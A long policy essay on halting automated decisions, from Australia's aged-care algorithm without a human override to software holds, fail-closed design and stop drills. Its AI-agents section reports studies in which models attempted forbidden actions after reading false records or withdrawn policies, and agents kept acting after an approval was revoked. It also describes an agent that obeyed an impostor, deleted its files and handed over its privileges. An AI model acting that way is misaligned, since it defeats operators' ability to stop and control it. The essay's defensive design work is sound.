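Since November 2025, older Australians who want government-funded help at home have been assessed with the Integrated Assessment Tool. A trained assessor interviews the person and enters the findings. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. A second official, the assessor delegate, checks the data against the assessor's notes and signs off. Neither official can change the result, even if both think it is clinically wrong.

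Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the department's early guidance promised assessors an override, but that the function was gone by the time the tool went live. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* adds that the government removed it against expert advice. Funding ranges from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, and a one-level error changes funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

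The Minister for Aged Care, Sam Rae, gave the government's reasons on 4 June 2026, in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026). He said that a human always does the clinical assessment and that the automated part only applies the rules, which must be the same for everyone. He credited the new system with fairer results and shorter waits, saying that people had waited as long as 10 months for an assessment and that the median wait was now under a month. He denied that the aim was to save money.

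Equal treatment by a rule is fair only if the rule measures need reasonably well. Hindustan Times reports no public evidence that anyone has tested the tool's scores against the care people turned out to require. If assessors could change levels freely, a persuasive family might gain thousands of dollars a year that a quieter one would not, and offices would become less consistent with each other. The department could control favouritism without banning overrides, by requiring written reasons for each one and comparing override rates between assessors.

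Before any remedy reached the assessors, dissatisfied people could only ask for a review after the decision. They made 989 requests, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system, by Liao's figures. SBS News gives 178 for the earlier year and dates the 989 to March. By early June the department had finalised 606:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
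| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

The action rate is 22% across all finalised requests and 59% across the 224 that ended in a decision either way. Neither figure measures the algorithm's error rate, because people with the worst results are more likely to complain, and some successful requests may have concerned the assessor's data rather than the algorithm.

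Rae preferred another figure, that only 0.5 per cent of people assessed had sought a review. That is weak evidence of satisfaction, since families often don't know how the scoring led to their result. He still used the review data to forecast demand for a new remedy, which he described in the department's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2 July 2026). A delegate who accepts the data but thinks the result fails to meet the person's needs will be able to refer the case to the Secretary, the department's top official, who may apply some discretion. Families will not be able to start this process, although they keep their right to a review. Rae said that the precise trigger was still open to consultation and that he expected very few cases.

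That forecast may be too low, because delegates see every result, while families have to know that they can complain. The tool had handled 260,000 assessments in about six months. If delegates referred 1% of them, the Secretary's office would receive roughly 20 cases each working day. The existing review process takes 90 days. Rae wanted the new one to be rapid but set no time limit. Referral also moves the decision from someone who knows the case to someone who has never met the person.

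The government also made smaller changes. On 3 June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, whose rapid decline the tool had not rated as urgent. It also began a three-month review of the priority mechanism, though Egan (2026) reported in *Human oversight not part of IAT review* that the review did not cover human oversight. From 29 June, delegates could send an assessment back if it contained a clear input error, such as a mistyped answer. This does not help when the algorithm scores a correct answer badly.

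On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a 104-page report on the tool. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the main findings: the department had administered the system unreasonably, assessors had no legal power to replace its decisions, and public information did not adequately explain how answers became results. The department cited 22,000 live trials in 2023, but the Ombudsman said they concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. Orange City Life quotes Anderson as saying that the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created.

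The ombudsman's 10 recommendations include a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that he doubted the July route was enough. His investigation did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy or count wrong results, so it supports giving assessors a power to correct errors but does not show how often they would need it. One family complained after the tool gave their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, a wait of ten to eleven months, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*.

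The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process. On 16 October the government announced a review route for exceptional circumstances, which should open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year. In late November a Senate committee made 19 recommendations, including immediate changes to the law so that clinicians can override the result at the point of assessment (HeadTopics, *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*). Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, also reports that the committee linked flawed scoring to severe delays in care.

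Opposition senator Anne Ruston had already introduced a bill to restore the override. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* claims that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the lower house, but a campaign page is weak evidence for that.

Restoring the override would not give assessors the power to stop processing, and a stop alone would badly serve the people they assess. At the end of June, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, and holding a new classification would leave a frail person with even less. When an assessor contests a level as too low, the department could pay for the algorithm's level at once and hold only the decision on the difference. That would be a sensible safe state for a system that grants support.

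### Does putting a person there help at all?

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green would warn against treating an override as a sufficient safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they legitimise government algorithms by relying on checks that people can't perform. This conclusion rests on research showing that people defer to a machine when it is wrong (automation bias), overrule it when it is right, and lose attention when they watch a process that rarely needs them. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

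The aged-care tool fits his account of legitimation rather well, though it is an extreme case. Ministers point to the human who conducts every assessment, yet that human can't change the result. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department also blamed assessors for inappropriate results. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price call a person in this position, who takes the blame without having control, a "liability sponge", a term borrowed from earlier work on aviation.

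Crootof, Kaminski and Price partly answer Green by arguing that a person in an automated process can do several jobs, such as correcting errors, giving reasons or treating the subject with dignity. They want lawmakers to choose the job first and then regulate the whole arrangement around it, since a person who is poor at catching errors may still be good at explaining a decision. But they share much of Green's pessimism and warn that combining people and machines can bring out the weaknesses of both. Perez instead replies that a stop can operate without any human, and that a law about stopping should therefore not begin by requiring one at what is often the weakest point.

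Green's objection is strongest where an official must check every output, as a delegate who signs off hundreds of assessments does. It is weaker where a reviewer responds to a flag with a specific claim, such as that a tax record belongs to someone else. The Australian reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on, so people can disagree with an algorithm when they have a reason to look. But nobody has shown that those reviewers were right each time, and their record doesn't cover errors for which no one requested a review. Green's demand for evidence before adoption therefore still stands. An agency could meet part of it by planting known errors in the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

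### Internal control functions

Unlike a clerk, lawyers, auditors and compliance staff can see the pattern across cases, the signed delegation and the date the power expired. They are usually the only people inside the organisation who can tell whether it has authority to decide at all. They should be able to hold a class of cases, or every decision that depends on a disputed power.

Internal lawyers are in a difficult position because they work for the people whose output they would stop. In the case of the Australian employment department's unlawful benefit cancellations, lawyers had raised the problem almost 10 months before the pause. A memo alone only puts a lawyer's objection on record, but a lawyer who can also hold a class of cancellations for five days without the programme manager's consent forces the manager to answer it.

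Controllers can misuse the power to stop processing. If they take the blame for every harm but never for a delay, they will hold anything doubtful, or use holds to win unrelated arguments with programme staff. An agency can discourage both by publishing the reason for each hold and its consequences. Controllers also have to look for problems before they can stop them. The Ombudsman criticised the aged-care department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults and for failing to verify that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications.

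### Regulators and courts

An outside authority can compare many operators and order a halt that none of them wants. But it usually intervenes late and depends on what the operators disclose. Regulators are suited to broad stops, such as withdrawing a model or suspending a programme. Courts can also protect a single claimant if the law lets them act before the decision takes effect.

A regulator with the power to act alone can act quickly, as the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, European regulators on 12 March and the US regulator on 13 March, days after the second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. American workplace inspectors have much weaker powers. An inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor must ask a court to order it.

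Regulators who order a stop risk lawsuits, political anger and large costs to people who did nothing wrong. They can also stop too much, or persist after a court objects. When a judge blocked the deepwater drilling moratorium of 2010, the Interior Department withdrew the order and issued a second one with the same effect. The judge treated this as contempt. Perez explains that an appeals court disagreed because the injunction covered only the first order, not the department's power to issue another. Published reasons and a fixed end date wouldn't prevent regulators from reissuing a blocked order, but they would make the new order easier to challenge.

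### Automatic monitors

A monitoring program can check every case within seconds, and it has no career to risk by stopping the process. However, it detects only what its designers chose to measure. Needless stops don't affect the program, so the agency has to account for the harm they cause when it sets the threshold.

A monitor that only alerts people depends on how they interpret the alert. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, alarms showed high pressure in the equipment. Staff attributed it to a common, long-standing problem with condensate, but a toxic chemical was causing the pressure, and its release killed four workers. Process plants therefore add a separate safety system that shuts the process down when a reading crosses a limit. In a common design, losing power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state, so a broken monitor causes a stop.

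Saboteurs target automatic stops. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Had it worked as planned, the plant would have kept running while attackers controlled its last protection. A payment monitor could also be sabotaged, so staff outside the team that runs the pipeline should test it regularly with fake faults. The monitor can safely place a short hold on a class of cases, but a person should decide whether to extend or lift the hold.

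### Checking who is asking

The proof of identity required for a command should depend on what the command can do. The AI agent described earlier obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name. Only one of its actions, shutting down, was a stop. It also deleted its files, which can permanently destroy evidence, and handed over its privileges, which gave the stranger more power. A stop command should only stop the system, so that even an impostor can do little with it.

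On Victorian railways, drivers, guards and gatekeepers could all call for an urgent stop. They carried detonators, small charges that they clipped to the rail to warn an approaching train. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, a driver who ran over one had to stop, and he didn't need to know who had placed it. If no further signal followed, he had to assume there was danger.

For a single case, the invented agency can likewise accept the daughter's call, record her name and number, place the hold and verify her story afterwards. She doesn't need to be the account holder, but the clerk shouldn't read her the file. An order to stop the whole pipeline should require a secure login from someone on a short list, with a deputy available at night, because otherwise an anonymous caller could cut off new payments to thousands of applicants.

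### Protecting the person who stops

In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on punishing workers who use their right to refuse dangerous work. The company had reprimanded two men and sent them home without pay for refusing to work on a wire screen through which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. Because the ban covers only physical danger, a clerk who holds 50 cancellations because the rule looks wrong needs protection from other laws or her employer's own policy.

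An employer that tells staff to stop processing at a low threshold has to accept that they will be wrong most of the time. Disciplining them for needless holds punishes them for following the rule. Discipline should depend on whether the person had reasonable grounds at the time, and only a knowingly false flag should count as misconduct. Even if no manager threatens anyone, ranking clerks by cases closed per day penalizes holds, because each hold lowers the clerk's score.

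### Fewer approvals to stop than to restart

Needing a second signature before stopping prevents some mistakes and causes others. Suppose three officials judge independently. Each approves 80% of needed stops and 10% of needless ones. When the question is whether to restart, each approves 80% of safe restarts and 10% of unsafe ones. Keep the earlier figures, with a harm of 1,000 for letting a fault run and a cost of 50 for a needless hold, and suppose there is a 30% chance that the fault is real. The average loss per flag then depends on how many of the three must agree:

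| Approvals required | Average loss when deciding to stop | Average loss when deciding to restart |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 12 | 82 |
| Two of three | 32 | 12 |
| All three | 146 | 17 |

With three approvers, it is best to require one approval for a stop and two for a restart, because the more serious error is refusing a stop that is needed or approving a restart that is not safe. Requiring all three to approve a stop would block almost half of all needed stops.

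The result depends on the numbers. If only 6% of flags were right, a second approval would be worth having even for a stop, because the average loss would be 7.6 with two approvals and 13.2 with one. A second approval is also more useful when the stop itself causes a larger loss, which supports letting one clerk hold one case but requiring two senior people to halt the pipeline. The approvals also have to be independent. If all three officials rely on the same dashboard, the extra signatures add little except delay, because a fault in the dashboard can mislead all of them.

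## How software suspends processing

Whether a hold stops the payment instruction depends on where the software checks for holds and how soon after the check it acts.

### One case with a hold on it

In the case of the claimant matched to another person's tax record, the pipeline has already run the tax match and applied the rule when the claimant's daughter phones at 11:20. It is due to write the letter and send the payment instruction that afternoon. The clerk's flag creates a hold, which is stored as a record with a number, the cases it covers, a reason and a time.

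The tax match and the rule can keep running on a held case, because they change only the agency's own database. The letter and the payment instruction have effects outside the agency, so the software checks for a hold immediately before each of them:

```
When a flag arrives:
    lock the hold list
    add a hold (number, cases covered, reason, time)
    unlock the hold list
    confirm the hold to the person who raised the flag

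Before each step with an outside effect:
    lock the hold list
    if an open hold covers this case:
        park the step
    else:
        carry out the step and record it
    unlock the hold list

When a release arrives:
    if the signature is valid and the signer may release this hold:
        lock the hold list
        close the hold that the release names
        unlock the hold list
        return the parked steps to the queue
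```

The signature is a digital code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that the software can verify. Without it, the hold stays open even if a timer runs out or someone restarts the server. A release closes only the hold it names. The software checks the list again before it runs the returned step, so if a lawyer has separately put the whole class on hold, the claimant's case stays suspended after a reviewer resolves her daughter's flag.

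### The gap between checking and acting

Suppose the pipeline checked the hold list only at 9:00, when it loads the day's cases, and sent payment instructions at 17:00. The daughter's flag would arrive after the check, so the benefit would end even though the case had an open hold.

Checking for flags one minute before each instruction is much better, but it still misses any flag raised in that last minute. If 10 flags arrive at random times during each eight-hour day, each has a 1 in 480 chance of arriving in its own case's last minute. The agency would miss about five flags in a year of 250 working days, one or two of them justified.

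With the lock, the software can't add a hold while a step is running, or run a step while it is adding a hold, so every flag arrives either before the check or after the payment. Programmers call a check and an action "atomic" when nothing can happen between them.

A lock is practical when the hold list and the payments are in the same system, but a bank or another department may run the payments. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an alternative for AI agents that act on approvals they read earlier. The approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact action, and the system that makes the change uses up the permission in the same operation. At the agency, the hold service could issue a permission, valid for five seconds, to end one named benefit. A flag that arrives during those five seconds may be too late, but the clerk can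 find out almost at once whether the payment has ended.

In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, coding agents fixed a bug and then tried to publish the result after the owner had withdrawn approval. A service that checked only whether the files had changed accepted all twelve attempts, while one that checked the approval at the moment of publishing accepted none. The approval check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds, so speed is rarely a good reason to leave it out.

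The permission must also match the action exactly. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security notices about three agent products. In 12 of them, an approval didn't cover what the agent then did. In the other five, an approval still applied after the facts behind it had changed, for instance because someone had rewritten the approved script. A permission to end "this claimant's benefit" should therefore name the benefit, the amount and the version of the tax record the decision relied on.

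### When the hold service is unreachable

The pipeline usually checks the hold list by calling a separate service over a network, and sometimes the service doesn't respond. The pipeline fails closed if it then waits, and fails open if it continues as though there were no hold.

The agency's cancellations should fail closed. A one-hour outage would then delay about 60 cancellations by an hour, which does little harm, whereas failing open could cut off someone whose case is on hold. The monthly payment run, however, should fail open. Suppose the agency also places holds on payments it suspects are fraudulent. If the hold service goes down on payday, failing closed would leave every claimant without money in order to withhold a few suspect payments. The run should go ahead, and staff should check the suspect payments afterwards. The agency has to make this choice for each step before an outage,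 by asking which result is closer to the safe state.

A pipeline can also work from a recent copy of the hold list for a limited time. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents through digitally signed mandates, each checkpoint keeps its own copy of the withdrawn permissions and stops approving actions once the copy is older than a set limit. The agency sends roughly one cancellation a minute, so with a 15-minute limit, at most about 16 would go out after a hold order that the network failed to deliver. A shorter limit lets fewer through but makes brief network faults more likely to stop processing.

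### Abort, finish the step, or pause

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories by what happens to the power that drives the moving parts. Each category has a fairly close counterpart in software. The motor manufacturer JVL reproduces the categories in a product manual.

| Stop category | Machine | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately and stops without control | Abort: the operating system kills the process |
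| 1 | Uses its power to stop under control, then loses it | Each worker finishes the current step, then shuts down |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | Each worker pauses and keeps its place |

An abort is the fastest way to halt processing, but it can leave cases half done. If the agency's software stops after sending a payment instruction but before recording it, staff can't tell from the agency's own files whether the benefit has ended. With eight worker processes running in parallel, an abort could leave up to eight such cases for staff to resolve by hand. Finishing the current step first (category 1) avoids this, but could let up to eight more cancellations go out. An abort is better when the next few seconds could do serious and permanent damage, such as when an AI agent is deleting files. For the agency, category 1 is probably better, because staff can reverse eight recorded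 cancellations more easily than they can investigate eight cases whose outcome is unknown.

After a category 0 stop, a machine has to reset to its initial state, according to Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*. Similarly, an aborted pipeline has to determine how far each case had got before it can restart. Pausing avoids this, so a category 2 stop suits a hold on a single case. But a paused worker can still act. In Universal Robots' industrial robots, the safety control system checks that the robot stays in position after a category 2 stop. A paused pipeline needs a similar monitor. The machinery standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

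An emergency stop also has to be easy to use. Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function* describes one that works at all times and that anyone can trigger by hand, alone and without instructions. A shutdown procedure that exists only as a 12-page document would fail this standard.

People still need the service after the software stops. In non-binding guidance, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, recommends that high-risk systems have a way to be deactivated immediately and a continuity plan for restoring the work. For a system that grants benefits, the plan might involve having officers approve urgent payments by hand. Without a continuity plan, managers will hesitate to stop the system.

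### What a stop has to reach

Work continues in more places than the main program. At the invented agency, an order to stop all cancellations has to reach at least these:

| Where the work is | What can happen after the order | What the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Queued jobs | A worker sends an instruction that has been in the queue since morning | A hold check when the job runs, not just when it joins the queue |
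| Scheduled tasks | The overnight run starts as usual | A hold check at the start of every run |
| Retries | Software resends an instruction that failed earlier | A hold check before each attempt, and a number on each instruction so that it takes effect only once |
| Copies in other systems | A housing office acts on its own copy of "benefit ended" | A correction to every recipient, with confirmation that each has applied it |
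| Contractors | A printing company posts letters from yesterday's file | A named contact, a contractual duty to stop, and a count of what has already gone out |
| Letters and payments already sent | The claimant has no money for rent | A way to make up for the effect |

The boundaries of the order matter too, as the Australian cancellations that continued under a neighbouring provision showed.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a successful stop can mislead. In their example, an agent has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, withdraws the agent's access and sees its process end. These signs are all accurate, but a remote worker process can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase. Two widely used protocols for connecting agents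 to tools and to each other treat cancellation as a request, so cancelling a task doesn't guarantee that the underlying work has ended.

One remedy is to cancel an action at its source and also refuse it where it would take effect. In a small test suite, an effect scheduled before the stop still went through in runs that only cancelled the task, and in a run that withdrew the authority but didn't block the effect at its destination. When the software did both, it refused the late effect, even after a restart. These were scripted runs without real providers, so they show that the mechanism works, but not how often late effects occur.

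Zhu and Wang also warn against stopping too much. A remote worker may be running jobs for two customers, and killing it to stop one customer's job would interrupt the other's. The agency's printing company presumably prints appointment letters as well as cancellations. An order that identifies the affected letters by rule number lets the company pull those and post the rest.

In this design, an attempt to stop processing can have three results: confirmed, known to be incomplete, or impossible to determine. A timeout never counts as confirmation. For example, if an agency calls its printing company to stop letters from going out and nobody answers, the agency should record that it doesn't know whether they have gone out, and keep trying.

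### When one of eight workers misses the stop

Suppose the agency's eight worker processes each handle an eighth of the day's 500 cancellations, and one of them misses an order to stop the whole pipeline, much as one of Knight Capital's eight servers missed an update. The leakage is

500 ÷ 8 = 62.5 cancellations a day

The faulty rule makes 6% of cancellations wrong, so nearly 4 people a day still wrongly lose their benefit. If the review takes 10 working days and nobody notices, about 41 people lose it in total, including those affected in the hour before the other seven workers stop. The total would have been about 4 with a complete stop and 300 with a logged objection. Because the incomplete stop prevents most of the harm, the remaining wrongful cancellations are easy to overlook, and a fall from 500 cancellations a day to 62 looks like success on a chart. The correct number is zero, so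 an alarm should go off at the first cancellation after the stop.

More cases could still be processed if all eight workers draw from one shared queue, because the remaining worker keeps taking cases after the others stop, limited only by its speed. A worker that is normally idle half the time could cancel about 125 benefits a day.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, created a leak of this kind in a test system. The system had eight gateways, programs that check an AI agent's requests before passing them to its tools. When someone withdrew the agent's permission, two relay servers each forwarded the withdrawal to four of the gateways. The researchers cut the link between one relay and its gateways. That relay still accepted and stored the withdrawal, so the delivery looked successful to the sender, but its four gateways received 112 of the 225 requests and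 let them all through. The result was identical in all 30 rounds on each of two separate installations. About half the requests got through because the researchers had cut off half the gateways, so the share doesn't estimate how often such failures happen in practice.

A repeat of the test used a live agent that chose each action after seeing the result of the last. When every gateway had received the withdrawal, they refused all 31 of the agent's later requests and nothing took effect. When some gateways had not received it, they allowed 344 requests, and 145 changes to files and databases went through.

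Confirmation from the gateways isn't conclusive either. Liu and colleagues compared several rules for declaring a withdrawal complete in eight constructed cases. A rule that relied on the relay having stored the message was wrong in seven of them, and one that relied on the gateways' own receipts was wrong in five. The rule that was right in all eight also required evidence from the place where the effect would occur. The agency would therefore need to check how many benefits have ended in the payment system since the order, as well as whether the workers have stopped.

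A worker that is cut off from the network can't receive a stop message, so each worker's permission to cancel benefits should expire automatically. If workers had to renew that permission every 15 minutes, the one that missed the stop would send about two more cancellations instead of 62 a day. The agency could also put the hold check in the payment system, which all eight workers have to use. It would then have only one check to maintain, at the point where mistakes cause harm.

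### Making up for what has already gone out

A compensating action offsets an earlier one that the agency can't undo. For example, the agency can't take back a letter that a claimant has read, but it can phone her and send a correction. The agency should prepare these actions when it designs the pipeline, because staff who improvise them during an incident will probably miss some recipients.

| What has gone out | Compensating action | What it can't restore |
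|---|---|---|
| An instruction that ended a benefit | Restart the benefit and pay the arrears the same day | Missed rent, bank charges |
| A letter | A phone call and a written correction | Days of worry, or a decision to move out |
| A notice to another office | A correction, with confirmation that the office has applied it | Decisions the office has already made |

If the first flag about the faulty rule comes two days late and the stop takes an hour, the rule will have ended about 106 benefits, about 64 of them wrongly. The agency could review each case before paying, or restart all 106 benefits at once and review them afterwards. Restarting them all means paying about 42 people who no longer qualify, a loss of 2,100 units if each counts for 50. Each wrong cancellation does 1,000 units of harm. Even if a late restart prevented only a tenth of that harm, it would prevent 6,400 units in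 total, so restarting them all is the better choice.

A hold on a claimant's file must not block the compensating payments for her arrears, so it should name the actions it forbids rather than freeze everything. The software also has to record each compensating payment so that a retry doesn't pay the arrears twice.

Compensation can also cause harm. If the original error was an overpayment, demanding the money back may leave the claimant as badly off as a wrong cancellation would. The agency may do better to write off small sums or let the claimant repay slowly.

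### AI agents

An operator can tell an AI agent to stop, but the model may not obey. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) distinguishes instructions to the model from checks in the software that runs its tools. In one test, the models read text containing a false record, after which GPT-5.1 attempted a forbidden action every time, GPT-4.1-mini attempted one 99.4% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. A check outside the model blocks any high-risk action that lacks a valid signed token, whatever the model writes. This guarantee follows from the design, provided every such action goes through the check.

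Telling the agent about a stop is still worthwhile. Santos-Grueiro gave five newer models tasks in which someone withdrew an approval partway through. Notifying the models promptly prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without notice, all five models usually went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have shown them the change. An agent that knows about the stop can also switch to permitted work instead of repeating a request that the software keeps refusing.

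*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) places the outside check at a "policy enforcement point", which examines every tool call at the moment of use so that an agent can't rely for hours on a broad permission it received at the start. The paper reviews 89 sources and still lists enforcement while the agent is running among the main unsolved problems. Mandato uses a fixed rule with three possible outcomes: permit the action, ask a person, or refuse. It refuses if the tool is unknown or the mandate has expired, and no language model takes part in the decision.

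To stop an agent, its operator would normally set the enforcement point to refuse the agent's tool calls, starting with the next one, and revoke the agent's credentials, the keys and tokens that let it into email accounts, databases and payment systems. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the enforcement point's position determines which operations it can detect and which effects it can block. Revoking a credential protects services that check it directly, but Zhu and Wang point out that this may not invalidate other credentials derived from it or stop work that a provider has already accepted. The operator should meanwhile preserve the agent's logs and memory, because investigators will need them.

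Many developers rely instead on the pause and cancel functions in agent frameworks, the software kits used to build agents. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tests six of these kits against a strict definition of stopping. Under this definition, none of the run's restricted actions may happen while a person considers a request. A rejected action must never happen, an action must not happen twice after a restart, and nothing further may happen after a cancellation or timeout. None of the kits met the full definition. Five let a person approve an action before it happened, but in all five the pause stopped only the branch that had asked for approval, and a parallel action went ahead. With such a pause at the agency, another process could post the letter while a clerk was still reviewing the payment instruction.

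With live models in control, this fault occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. It occurred every time a model planned the two actions in parallel. However, models did so in at most 14% of responses in a separate measurement, and they made changes one at a time on more realistic customer-service tasks, so the fault may be rare in ordinary use. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds every action until someone decides. The gate blocked all the measured failures and added about a millisecond to each change, but it works only for actions that pass through it.

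Agents also keep copies of their instructions. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tests agents whose stored memory still contained a withdrawn policy. They took a dangerous action in 62 of 360 trials (17.2%). A guard that checked actions at the tools did not change that rate, while a filter that removed withdrawn policies before the agent read them reduced it to 2.2%. A stricter guard may well have worked, but the result is a good reason for a stop to delete or filter old instructions in an agent's memory as well as check its actions.

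### Stop drills

The US workplace safety agency OSHA says that employers should check a robot's stopping performance during periodic testing, and that records of these tests are an effective way to track the robot's safety. A software pipeline needs the same testing and record-keeping, because its operators may otherwise never use the full stop until an emergency.

AESIA recommends a different kind of exercise, a "forced error" mode in which the system produces some wrong results to test whether the people overseeing it notice. It limits this mode to test environments because an error planted in live operation could have real effects. The stop drill, however, has to run on the live system, because a test copy of the pipeline can't show whether the eighth worker in the live one halts when a stop is issued. The drill uses invented claimants whose payment instructions go to a test account.

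If the agency assigns these dummy cases to workers at random, the chance that n cases all miss the one faulty worker in eight is (7/8)ⁿ. A drill with 10 cases would expose the fault only 74% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 23 cases. Sending one dummy case to each worker exposes the fault with only eight. Pausing the real cancellations for an hour during the drill delays about 60 of them, which is acceptable for a realistic test.

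The drill should start with a flag, such as a phone call to a clerk who doesn't know that it is a drill, so that it measures the whole time to halt. Liu and colleagues divide a withdrawal of permission into six stages, which also make a good record sheet:

| Stage | What the agency records |
|---|---|
| The hold service records the order | Times of the first flag and of the order, and who gave it |
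| The service queues the order for delivery | The list of workers and contractors that should receive it |
| The network reports delivery | Failed or repeated attempts |
| Each recipient stores the order | The time for each recipient, and any that didn't answer |
| Each worker starts refusing cancellations | A receipt from each of the eight workers |
| No further cancellation takes effect | The payment system's own count of benefits that ended after the order |

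The record should also list any cases left half done and the compensating payments staff made. In some drills the agency should switch off the hold service to see whether the cancellations fail closed, or disconnect one worker to see how long anyone takes to notice. At least one drill a year should be at night, when the deputy has to answer. The agency should also repeat the drill after every change to the pipeline, because a list of workers made in January won't include a ninth added in March.

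## What happens to stopped cases, and who may order processing to resume

A hold lasts until someone has reviewed the case, and who bears the cost of waiting depends on which decision was stopped. The invented benefit agency keeps paying while a cancellation is on hold, but an applicant whose application is held receives no money in the meantime.

### Freezing a case, keeping the old position, or paying in the meantime

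Freezing a case means taking no further step on it. Keeping the earlier position means treating the person as though the disputed decision had never happened. If a cancellation hasn't been issued yet, the benefit continues under either approach. They differ once the benefit has ended, because a freeze then leaves the claimant without it. Provisional relief gives people something they didn't have before, such as a basic payment while officials check a new claim.

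| Interim position | A benefit that ended last week | A new application | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the case | The claimant stays without money | The applicant waits without money | Hardship for people with good claims |
| Keep the earlier position | Payments restart | The applicant had no payments, so he still waits | The agency pays some people who don't qualify |
| Provisional relief | Payments restart, perhaps in part | The applicant gets a basic amount | The agency may never recover the money |

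In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, because an eligible person could otherwise have nothing to live on while she argues her case. Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, still uses that ruling as its standard for hearings. The current rules, in eCFR's *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries*, normally require a state to give a patient at least 10 days' notice before ending or reducing her services. If she asks for a hearing before the date in the notice, the services generally continue until the state decides her case.

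A state can allow up to 90 days to request a hearing, but a patient who asks more than 10 days after her services ended will normally go without them until the hearing is decided.

Under an exception that matters for automated systems, the state may also end services before the decision if the hearing shows that the only issue is one of law or policy. The exception presumably keeps individual hearings from delaying a change in the law for everyone. But a patient keeps her services if she says the state has confused her with someone else, and may lose them if she says the rule itself is unlawful, even though a bad rule can hurt far more people than one mistaken identity.

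If a patient keeps her services during an appeal and loses, the state may recover the cost of those it provided only because of the appeal. Perkins notes in advice for legal advocates that the patient doesn't owe anything for other care she received in that time. At the invented agency, a claimant on 600 a month who waited three months for a decision and lost would owe 1,800. The debt grows with the agency's delay, so slow reviews put the most pressure on people to give up the benefit or not to object at all. The agency could limit this by not recovering benefits paid after its deadline for a decision.

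### The review queue

How long people wait depends mostly on how close the reviewers are to capacity. The invented agency holds the 10 cases that people flag each day, and its three reviewers clear an average of 4 each, for a capacity of 12. The standard model for this queue, M/M/3, assumes that flags arrive at random at a steady average rate and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that cases wait in a single line and nobody withdraws.

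The work arriving each day would keep a = 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 reviewers busy, and the three reviewers are busy ρ = 10 ÷ 12 = 83% of the time. With B = (a³ ÷ 6) ÷ (1 − ρ) = 15.6, the rest follows:

chance that a new case has to wait = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2 + B) = 70%

average number waiting = 0.70 × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) = 3.5

Adding the 2.5 cases that reviewers are working on gives about 6 cases in the system. Since 10 arrive each day, the average stay is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 days.

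| Flags a day | Three reviewers: cases in the system | Average stay | Four reviewers: cases in the system | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.6 days | 3 | 0.3 days |
| 11 | 12 | 1.1 days | 4 | 0.3 days |
| 11.5 | 24 | 2.1 days | 4 | 0.4 days |
| 13 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 6 | 0.5 days |

One extra flag a day doubles the number of cases in the system, and another half a flag a day doubles it again. At 13 flags a day, three reviewers fall behind by one case a day. After a year of 250 working days, about 250 cases are waiting, and a new case waits about 21 working days for review. Real queues are probably worse, because flags cluster and reviewers take holidays.

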